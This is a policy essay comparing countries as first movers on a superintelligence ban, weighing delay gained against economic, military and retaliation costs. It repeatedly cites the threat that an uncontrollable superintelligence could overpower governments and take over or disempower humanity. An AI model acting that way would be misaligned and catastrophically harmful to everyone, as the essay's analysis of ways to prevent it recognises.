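# Choosing the First Country to Ban Superintelligence: Cost Against Impact

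## What a national ban on superintelligence is, and why the first country matters

A national ban on superintelligence is one country's law against developing AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies have said they intend to build such a system. People who campaign for a ban mainly fear that nobody could control it and that human extinction could follow. They ultimately want a worldwide ban, because they think the danger would remain if developers in other countries could continue the work. A national ban is one way to start.

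Somebody then has to choose which country to start with. The countries that could pass a ban with little sacrifice do hardly any of the work it would stop. That work happens mainly in the United States and then China, which would give up the most by stopping it.

In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought the call for a ban to a wide public. The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, and they asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The US senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill in September 2026, wants a permanent ban instead, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

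As of early December 2026, no country is known to have put a ban on developing superintelligence into law, so the place of first mover is still open. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers have asked their prime minister to back a bill of their own, but the government has answered that a ban is not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

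### What the words cover

Advocates do not all mean the same thing by superintelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators for a ban, sets the bar very high in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its guide for campaigners: systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the word for AI that substantially surpasses humanity in every strategically relevant activity. The bar in the US bill is lower. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* includes systems that merely "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. (The US administration's usage is different again: it now applies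 "super intelligence" to all AI, a renaming that President Trump announced at the United Nations, according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026).)

How burdensome the law would be depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. ControlAI's wording would ban something that nobody yet sells, while the bill's wording might ban products that people use every day. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would do so, because its sponsors themselves say that AI already in use has the traits it would forbid. The objection has some force, since "a broad range of tasks" is considerably less than "almost all", and current models already match people on many kinds of work.

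A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Barnett and Scher say all three explicitly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. Most countries have no frontier developer.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments can see it more easily than anything else that goes into AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the largest data centres draw as much power as a small city, and that the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

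Compute is also the standard example of a precursor, which is a technology or input that a developer needs to build superintelligence but that is not itself superintelligence. Large training runs are another example. Most of the political trouble comes from the many other uses precursors have. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour's statement of ControlAI's position, lists some of these uses: weapons and battlefield systems, breakthroughs in biology, mathematics, and most of today's software development.

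### Three laws that people call a ban

Headlines use "ban" for at least three different laws, with different costs and different effects.

A prohibition forbids building superintelligence itself. In theory, a country would give up little by adopting one, since it leaves every existing product alone and rules out only something that might have come later. But it is hard to know when a developer is about to break it. Researchers have found scaling laws that link the compute spent on a model to its general performance, but as Miotti said in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, these laws don't let people predict what a given model will be able to do. An inspector therefore has no obvious point at which to step in. Forbidding only the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence does not help much, because a company can describe its goal in other words. Leahy and Alfour complain that some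 already do, and cite Anthropic's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

For this reason, a serious prohibition tends to expand beyond superintelligence itself. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt, forbids superintelligence and also activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour of ControlAI concede in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that an international prohibition would, at the least, slow general-purpose AI significantly, and that countries would forgo economic and military advantages. A prohibition that requires countries to give up the least would probably also stop the least.

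A precursor limit is a cap or pause on something that leads towards superintelligence, such as training runs above a certain size, new data centres, or the use of AI to do AI research. It restricts existing companies immediately, so the country bears the economic cost immediately too. Its impact depends on which precursor the law restricts. Leahy and Alfour argue that a US ban on new data centres would stop little, because companies would put the money into better algorithms, run stronger models in the data centres they already have, or build abroad. As evidence on algorithms, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. One small, old model is weak evidence about frontier models, though it is hard to dispute that training an equivalent model gets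 cheaper over time.

Leahy and Alfour's point about building abroad also applies to a ban on superintelligence itself, though they do not take it that far. Unless the law also applies to a company's work overseas, the company can avoid the ban through relocation, which means moving banned work, staff, money or chips to countries without a ban. Leahy and Alfour do accept the related point that stopping American companies everywhere would still leave Chinese ones free.

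A state that adopts a supply refusal targets development in other countries by declining to sell chips, chip-making machines, cloud services or expertise to anyone who might use them to build superintelligence. A country with no frontier developer can do this if it makes something frontier developers need. It loses export income and perhaps its customers' goodwill. Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation in response to any country that stays outside an agreement and tries to build superintelligence.

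A single statute can include more than one of these types of law. The Sanders bill, according to its summary, combines a prohibition with a pause on advanced AI development that would last until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. Almost all of the near-term cost would come from the pause. Comparing the cost of "a ban" across countries is meaningless unless the type of law is the same, because a prohibition in one country and a data-centre moratorium in another have little in common besides the name.

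### Why advocates look for a first mover

The idea of starting with national laws draws heavily on *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan that ControlAI published in 2024. In the first phase, countries adopt laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the second, they build an international oversight system, with an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes, so that rivalry between states does not undo the safeguards. The third phase is for developing powerful AI that stays under human control. Miotti described the 20 years to the Future of Life Institute as a "forcing function", meaning that planners with a specific number to meet have to check whether the measures, taken together, would hold for that long.

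The plan never assumed that a ban in one country would be enough. In the same interview, Miotti acknowledged that every company in one country might adopt a solution while a company in another country developed the same dangerous system. He also acknowledged that a government that restrains itself while others rush ahead will start to question why it should.

*The Direct Institutional Plan* turned this into a campaign. Individual nations would lead "by implementing these measures domestically first", then build enough consensus and pressure for a treaty. The measures are a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous capabilities and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced AI. ControlAI holds that each country that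 commits makes a global restriction more likely. The first-mover strategy depends on this claim, but the support offered for it is slight. More than 20 British parliamentarians backed the campaign in under three months, which is decent evidence that legislators will sign a statement after a briefing but does not show whether one government will copy another's law.

By 2026 the group was distinguishing more sharply between superintelligence and its strategic precursors. Leahy and Alfour think it good for a country to ban superintelligence unilaterally, because an uncontrollable system threatens the state that builds it as much as anyone else. But they see giving up precursors alone as "unilateral disarmament", a leap of faith that rivals have no reason to reward. They therefore want limits on precursors to come through international agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of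 countries has joined. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier list in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which includes hacking ability among the things a country should prohibit at home right away. Leahy and Alfour cite an Anthropic model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as an example of what makes precursors strategic. The advice may differ because the campaign guide is for any country, while the later piece is about the United States. A government that wants to follow ControlAI's advice on precursors still has to choose between the two.

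The group has also become more specific about which countries should act. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it globally, and negotiate an agreement with other countries. Miotti and colleagues describe an initial coalition that is motivated and powerful enough, and would put the G7 first because it contains the most powerful countries they are confident democratic pressure can sway. They would still keep at least one advocate in many other countries, since they cannot tell beforehand which will respond. They estimate about a 10% chance of an international ban on a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% on $500 million.

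Other proposals have no first mover in this sense because they begin with the two leading powers acting together. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs and forbids dangerous lines of research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a plan in 2026 that, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, has the same two countries strike a verified deal so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. A deal between the leading countries would directly restrict most of the work, and neither would have to stop while the other carried on, but nothing happens until the two rivals agree. A small country's ban is of little use if such a deal is close, but it might be very useful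 if the deal will not come without outside pressure and the ban can create some.

### The dilemma in its plainest form

A country of a few million people, with no frontier developer and no part in making chips, could ban superintelligence in a week. No company would close, and the army would lose nothing it has. The country might give up the chance to host a laboratory one day, but for most such countries that chance is small. The ban's direct effect, meaning the delay to superintelligence it would cause if no other country changed its policy, would be close to zero. Any benefit would have to come from its follower effect, the further delay expected because the ban makes bans elsewhere more likely.

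Forethought, a research organisation, expects that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, in American data centres and under American jurisdiction. If so, a US ban would apply directly to the companies doing the work. But Forethought also expects superintelligence to increase American military power enormously and make the country economically dominant, with a speculative illustration in which the US produces 99% of world output. A US government that believed even a small part of this would hesitate to ban superintelligence, especially if it thought China might continue developing it. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says in its textbook that without international coordination, countries are reluctant to regulate strictly on their own for fear of being left behind.

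Estimates of what the United States would give up by banning superintelligence depend on whether one thinks people could control it. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence, because the system could overpower any government's security forces. On that view, the United States would lose nothing worth having by renouncing superintelligence, and its real loss would be the precursors that a workable law must also restrict. An official who expects American engineers to keep control would count the loss of superintelligence too, and would reach a much higher estimate.

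The cost and impact of a ban rise together because the frontier work it would stop is also the work the country would lose. A ban could have a large impact at a lower cost if the country has power over frontier work without owning much of it, or if other countries give up the work too.

Someone choosing a first mover can begin by estimating what a ban in each candidate country would stop and what it would cost that country. The next step is to test the countries between the extremes of impact and cost, such as those that host part of a frontier laboratory or supply chips or the machines that make them. Then they can ask whether other countries would follow, since a small state's ban has value only if others do. If no single country looks like a good choice, the remaining options are a ban that takes full effect only when other countries adopt the same rule, or one that several countries pass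 together.

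## How to estimate what one country's ban would stop

A ban's direct effect is the delay it would cause on its own. Estimating it requires predicting when each country that could build superintelligence would do so without the ban, predicting how the ban would shift those dates, and calculating the difference. Predicting the dates is the hardest step.

### The weakest link

Superintelligence arrives as soon as one developer anywhere builds it, so the least restrictive country capable of building it limits how much delay bans can achieve. If every country except one bans the work, the date depends on how fast developers in that country progress, and stricter laws elsewhere won't slow them down.

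Economists call something with this structure a weakest-link public good. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), explained it with an island where each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds least, and a resident who already has a high dike gains nothing by raising it. A country that could not build superintelligence is like a resident with no coastline. Its ban would not change when superintelligence is built, at least until developers move there.

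Suppose three countries would reach superintelligence at dates T1, T2 and T3, in that order. Without a ban, the world gets superintelligence at T1. If the first country bans its development and the ban holds, the world gets it at T2, so the delay is T2 − T1. A ban by the second or third country alone delays nothing, because the first country still reaches superintelligence at T1. When several countries ban it together, the delay is the earliest date among the countries outside the group, minus T1.

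### An illustrative example

The dates here are invented to show the arithmetic. The United States would reach superintelligence in 24 months, China in 30, and the fastest other country in 48.

| Who bans | Superintelligence arrives | Delay | Delay if relocation brings the rest of the world forward to month 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 24 | None | None |
| United States | Month 30 | 6 months | 6 months |
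| China | Month 24 | 0 months | 0 months |
| Both | Month 48 | 24 months | 16 months |

An American ban alone gains 6 months, and a Chinese ban alone gains nothing while American developers are still working. Together the two bans gain 24 months, so China's ban adds 18 months if the United States already has one. The value of a country's ban therefore depends on which other countries have bans, and someone who scored countries one at a time would give China a zero and might rule it out.

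The last column accounts for relocation. Suppose a joint ban drives American and Chinese engineers, money and chips to a third country, which then arrives at month 40. The joint ban would gain 16 months. An American ban alone would still gain 6, because China arrives at month 30. Relocation would reduce that gain only if the work went to China or helped another country arrive before month 30. A ban in the third country alone would gain nothing, but once the United States and China had stopped, it could recover the 8 months lost to relocation, provided the developers had nowhere else to go.

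Nobody knows the real dates, or even their order. If there were a 10% chance that the two dates were swapped and China reached superintelligence first, a Chinese ban would delay superintelligence by an expected 0.6 months, and an American ban by 5.4 months.

The ban can also change when China would reach superintelligence, so T2 must be China's date with American developers stopped. That date could be later than in an open race if Chinese developers rely on American models, or earlier if Americans take their work to China.

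### Shares of compute and models

The United States has most of the world's AI hardware. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of large chip clusters and China had 15%. Because the two estimates measure different things, they don't show that China's share fell.

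Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated digest of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China.

A country's share of compute is a poor measure of its ban's impact. The United States has 72% of the compute and China has 10%, but in the example the American ban gains 6 months, while the Chinese ban gains 18 months if the United States has already stopped and nothing if it hasn't. The other countries' combined 18% is nearly twice China's share, but it is spread across many countries, none of them close behind the two leaders.

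These totals include much compute that frontier labs don't use. Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* that other users have most AI compute, although Anthropic and OpenAI may increase their share rapidly in the next few years. Most frontier developers also don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI points out. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have data centres in many countries. A ban that applies to a country's territory and a ban that applies to its companies would therefore stop different machines.

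Even the compute that goes into frontier research increases its speed less than proportionally. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those numbers, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Parrack puts the overall American advantage in compute at 9 to 1, but the American lead in research at only a few months.

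How much time a country's ban gains depends on how far behind the next country is. Counting the country's laboratories instead is a common mistake of the same kind. Stopping five frontier developers gains one month if a foreign rival is one month behind the best of them, while stopping a single developer that is ten months ahead of everyone else gains ten.

### The American lead over China

Recent estimates of this lead mostly fall between four months and a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 4–14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.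 The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at 4–8 months.

Caixin Global's digest, by contrast, puts the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart and describes them as near parity. Converting a gap in scores into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared models with downloadable weights to closed ones, regardless of country, the gap since January 2026 averaged 8 points and only four months. Either the best scores have been rising faster recently or the conversion is unreliable.

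The gap between two countries' models is hard to measure partly because scores jump from one model to the next. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the trailing country's best model rarely has exactly the same score as any earlier model from the leader. An analyst can measure back to the leader's model with the next higher score, measure back to the one with the next lower score, or fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and compare the lines. The first two methods misjudge the gap in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the fitted lines. All three methods use only public scores, so they leave out whatever each country's laboratories have in development.

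A bigger problem for estimating a ban's effect is that these figures describe the gap while both countries are racing. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The other comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training environments and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If American developers stopped, China would have no newer American models to distil or algorithms to copy.

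The AI Futures Project makes the same argument and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, compared with the 4–8 months that separate them now. The estimate is an informed guess, since American frontier work has never stopped for long enough to test it, but it is more relevant to judging a ban than the current gap. Using it in the example would move China's date from month 30 to month 36 and double the gain from an American ban.

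After catching up to where the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would still have to cover the remaining distance to superintelligence, with much less compute than the Americans had. If they covered it more slowly than the Americans would have, the delay would be longer than a year. It would be shorter if the ban sent people and chips to China. Ignoring relocation, a complete American ban might delay superintelligence by four months to a little over a year, or longer if Chinese progress depends very heavily on American work. A Chinese ban alone would cause almost no delay.

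### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Estimates that ignore relocation can be badly wrong, as China's ban on Bitcoin mining shows. Miners run specialised computers to process Bitcoin transactions and earn new coins. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), which summarises data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In June 2021 the government banned mining outright.

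*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that world mining power fell by 38% that month, which was roughly China's share just before the crackdown. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the low point to 27 June 2021. World mining power had almost fully recovered by 21 December and reached a new record in February 2022.

| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
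|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The United States gained the most. Kazakhstan more than doubled its share within a few months, then lost some of it after power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. Russia's share rose and then fell below where it had started, which surprised the Cambridge researchers because Russia has plenty of energy and is close to China. They suggest that its central bank's hostility to mining deterred miners. Cheap power helped countries attract miners, and so did the expectation that the government would leave them alone.

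Reported mining in China dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% of the world total in September. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers think it likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign internet connections until they felt safer. The data came from a few mining companies that pool their customers' computing power, covering about 37% of the network in mid-2021, and those companies could only see where a miner appeared to be. So the table probably exaggerates how much equipment left the country and how quickly. Covert mining has also continued. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, puts China back in third place with 14% of the world's mining.

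Anyone who estimated the ban's effect from China's share in April 2021 would have predicted a permanent loss of nearly half the world's mining, but the loss lasted about six months.

### Whether frontier AI would move as easily

Mining machines are unusually portable for industrial equipment. Their owners can ship them to a place with cheap electricity and start mining again. Frontier AI hardware is harder to move, mainly because chips are scarce. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip production is limiting new AI computing capacity and that additional factories take years to build. If a banning country kept its chips at home, developers who left could not quickly buy replacements. This would matter greatly for an American ban, given the 72%. Most of that protection would disappear if the law allowed owners to sell the chips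 abroad.

Developers would also need enormous data centres for the largest training runs, whereas a miner can work from a small site off the electricity grid. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, but warns that some may be less likely to get built than projects in the United States or Europe. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters gave planned dates of 2027 for a one-gigawatt site in India, 2028 for a three-gigawatt site in South Korea and 2030 for the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Few of these sites would be ready for a developer expelled in 2027, but there might be several to choose from by 2030.

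Large sites are also hard to hide, so a covert industry on the Chinese mining model seems unlikely for the biggest training runs, though this is less clear for smaller ones. AI chips are already smuggled in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. These figures cover only hardware that physically entered the country, not the computing power that Chinese customers rent from data centres abroad.

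AI work is in some ways easier to move than mining. An engineer in one country can run a training job on rented computers in another, so a company can move its computing without moving its staff. The staff can also leave and take their knowledge with them, and a trained model is a set of files that they can copy in hours. A mining company that relocated started earning again at its old rate, but it gave its new country no special advantage. If a team brought a frontier model and the methods behind it to Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would be able to build superintelligence years sooner.

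So computing would probably move abroad more slowly than Bitcoin mining did, while expertise could move faster. How much moves depends partly on how the law treats the people whose work it stops. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company that pauses on its own should move its researchers to alignment and product work instead of firing them. A country could apply the same idea by funding safety research on a large scale, since researchers with good jobs at home have less reason to leave.

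The example's shift from month 48 to month 40 for the rest of the world is a guess, and nobody has good data on this. A careful estimate would use several dates for the most likely destination, including one early enough to cancel most of the gain.

### How completely the work stops

The formula assumes that a ban stops all the relevant work in the country that passes it. Real laws may stop only some of it, and the delay can then be far shorter than the time the restriction lasts.

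Anthropic, for example, delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days.

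The forecasters got this figure from their model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the model, they delayed the pretraining run by six weeks but let research and development continue. Progress there depends heavily on that research, so postponing one run slows it only slightly. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even so, two or three weeks without pretraining would delay AI progress by about one day.

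Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's view, since Amodei is measuring the pause against Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland is estimating when anyone will have dangerous capabilities. A developer can fall back by weeks in the race while delaying the world by only days, and a country could do the same with a badly chosen law.

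Other measures do better in the same model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland expects that applying this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind the new one.

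A limit on research itself would have a much greater effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI research done by AI makes progress extremely fast) by about a year. These estimates all come from one group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland's medians for waiting periods have very wide ranges around them. It is still believable that laws that let research continue would cause little delay, and that limiting research would cause much more.

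For a national ban, the first step is to estimate how long it would delay the country itself. If an American law delayed American superintelligence by only two months, from month 24 to month 26, the world would gain only two months, even if China were much further behind. The gap to China is the most the world could gain, and a weak law would gain less.

### What the extra months are good for

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time and on who is ahead when it ends, so a longer delay is not necessarily better.

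*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows that a policy can reduce risk without delaying AI progress. In its economic model, a laboratory divides its compute between improving capabilities, safety research and serving customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when any new capability arrives, but it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions, and from 25% to 14% under milder ones. Of the rules Gan tested, the best one that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The numbers depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows. But if risk can fall that much without delay, months of delay alone are a poor measure of what a policy achieves.

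Delay can also do harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it later in a worse position. The AI Futures Project describes one way this could happen under an international agreement. While the agreement lasted, companies would accumulate compute that they weren't using to improve capabilities. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use all of that compute to build more powerful systems, and progress might be faster and more dangerous than it would have been without the agreement.

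A one-country ban may also change who develops superintelligence first. In the example, an American ban delays superintelligence by six months, and it is then built in China. Whether this is an improvement depends on how careful Chinese developers would be, and on whether the United States would keep its ban as they got close to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project assumes that it would not, and would have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

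Larsen and Dean say that their year of delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. The United States would need to use the six months gained by its own ban the same way. Safety research in that time might reduce the risk somewhat. If the United States also used the time to persuade China to stop, the delay in the example would grow by another 18 months, or by 10 if developers can relocate.

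## How to estimate what a ban would cost the country that passes it

The cost of a ban is the difference between how the country would fare with it and without it. That could be less than the size of the country's AI industry, because a ban might leave much of the industry alone, and some of the staff and money from the rest would go into other work. But it could also be more, because AI can make other industries more productive and the armed forces stronger.

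The cost of a ban depends heavily on whether it only stops further progress or also takes away services that people already use. In Astral Codex Ten's invented dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause has to ask whether the opponent is really worried about losing existing chatbots. MIRI's proposed agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers less assurance, because it would forbid deploying superintelligence as well as developing it. If a regulator decided that a model already on sale met the bill's broad definition of superintelligence, the country would lose that model as well as the chance of a better one.

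### Lost investment and output

An estimate can start with the spending that the ban would cancel. Spending on foreign equipment should be subtracted, because losing it does not reduce the country's own output. The value of what the idle workers and capital would produce elsewhere should also be subtracted.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. That is about 2% of US output, though some of the money goes to data centres abroad and much of it has nothing to do with training frontier models. Imports are a large part of the bill. Data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* put US imports of servers, graphics processors and related parts at about $24 billion in July 2025, up from $7 billion in January 2024. (The customs categories include some goods unrelated to AI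 and miss others that are related.)

Suppose a ban cancelled a third of the $650 billion in AI spending, and 40% of the cancelled spending would have gone on imports. The United States would directly lose about $130 billion of output, or 0.4% of its total. If half the workers and suppliers found other work within a year, the loss would fall to 0.2%. These shares are invented, but the example shows why the $650 billion is a poor guide to the cost of a ban.

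Most of what a country would lose from a moratorium on new data centres has not been built yet. In the Federal Reserve's data, known American capacity would be 29 times as large in 2030 as in July 2025 if companies built everything they had planned. The American share of known capacity outside China would fall from 83% to 54%, because other countries also have large building plans. The data cover only a fraction of the world's AI computing, and companies will not build every project. Still, if a moratorium sent American projects to those other countries, lifting it would not bring them back quickly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March, would keep a moratorium in place until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, so anyone estimating its cost has to guess how long that would take.

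### Lost access to future systems

The largest cost may be the lost benefits of systems that the country would never get to use. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) opposes the US bill partly because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. For the most advanced systems, the estimate depends on the chance that people could control them.

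Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 30 years of national income if people could control it, and that human extinction counts as a loss of 100 years of income. With a 5% chance of extinction, a country that gave up superintelligence would lose an expected benefit worth 23.5 years of income. With a 50% chance, it would avoid an expected loss worth 35 years. The break-even point is 23%, and it would be much lower for someone who also counted future generations.

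*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that a reckless state might gamble on a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that these are not the real odds and that building superintelligence would be suicide. On that view, the cost of forgoing superintelligence is negative. This assumes that nobody else builds it. If another country did, the banning country would face most of the danger anyway.

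A country that buys its AI abroad can ban development at home without losing access to future systems, unless its law also forbids their use or foreign suppliers stop selling to it.

### Military and strategic exposure

AI already has some military value. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn told a US congressional commission that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). To estimate what a ban would put at risk, an analyst needs to know how long a rival would take to catch up, what the rival could do once ahead, and how likely a conflict is in that period. The analyst can get the first from the estimates of the American lead, but the other two are much harder to estimate.

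The strategic loss also depends on the type of law. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can cap the compute that laboratories spend on research without losing its lead over China, provided it continues to deploy AI, because its lead in compute, unlike its lead in research, is several years long. If this is right, a data-centre moratorium is particularly damaging strategically, because it gives up the larger lead to restrict work that companies could partly continue in existing facilities.

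### Retaliation by stronger states

A stronger state might punish a ban that hurt its companies. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that President Trump has pressed allies to loosen their AI rules. The United States could also restrict access to its AI technology, which a small country cannot easily replace. The Biden administration introduced a rule to limit other countries' access, partly to secure the American lead, according to The Wire China. That rule was never a punishment for regulating AI, and the Trump administration dropped it in 2025.

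An analyst can estimate this cost by listing what the stronger state supplies, such as chips, cloud services, models and military protection, and multiplying the value of each by the chance of losing it and the likely duration of the loss. That chance probably rises with the ban's impact. Washington has little reason to punish a ban that inconveniences no American company, but much more if the ban stops a laboratory's research or its supply of chips. A country with power over frontier work, such as Britain or one that makes chips or chip-making machines, should therefore expect a higher cost than its own industry would suggest.

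### Enforcement

The US bill would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and destroy any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Even at $1 billion a year, the agency would cost a tiny fraction of what just four companies are spending.

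Mistakes and caution would probably cost the country more than the inspectors would. If the definition is vague and the penalty is dissolution, a sensible company will avoid anything that might be banned, including some work that the law allows. A precise definition reduces this loss but makes evasion easier.

Enforcing a ban abroad could be far more expensive. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that signatories to a global ban might have to use military force against a country that persisted, and cites the US strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. This cost applies to a great power that promises to prevent superintelligence everywhere, since a small country that went first could not take on that kind of enforcement.

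### The cost to the government that acts

Governments do not bear the national cost directly. They lose votes, donations, tax revenue and allies, and they count losses before the next election more heavily than later ones. (The lost tax revenue is already part of lost output, so it should not go into the national total again.)

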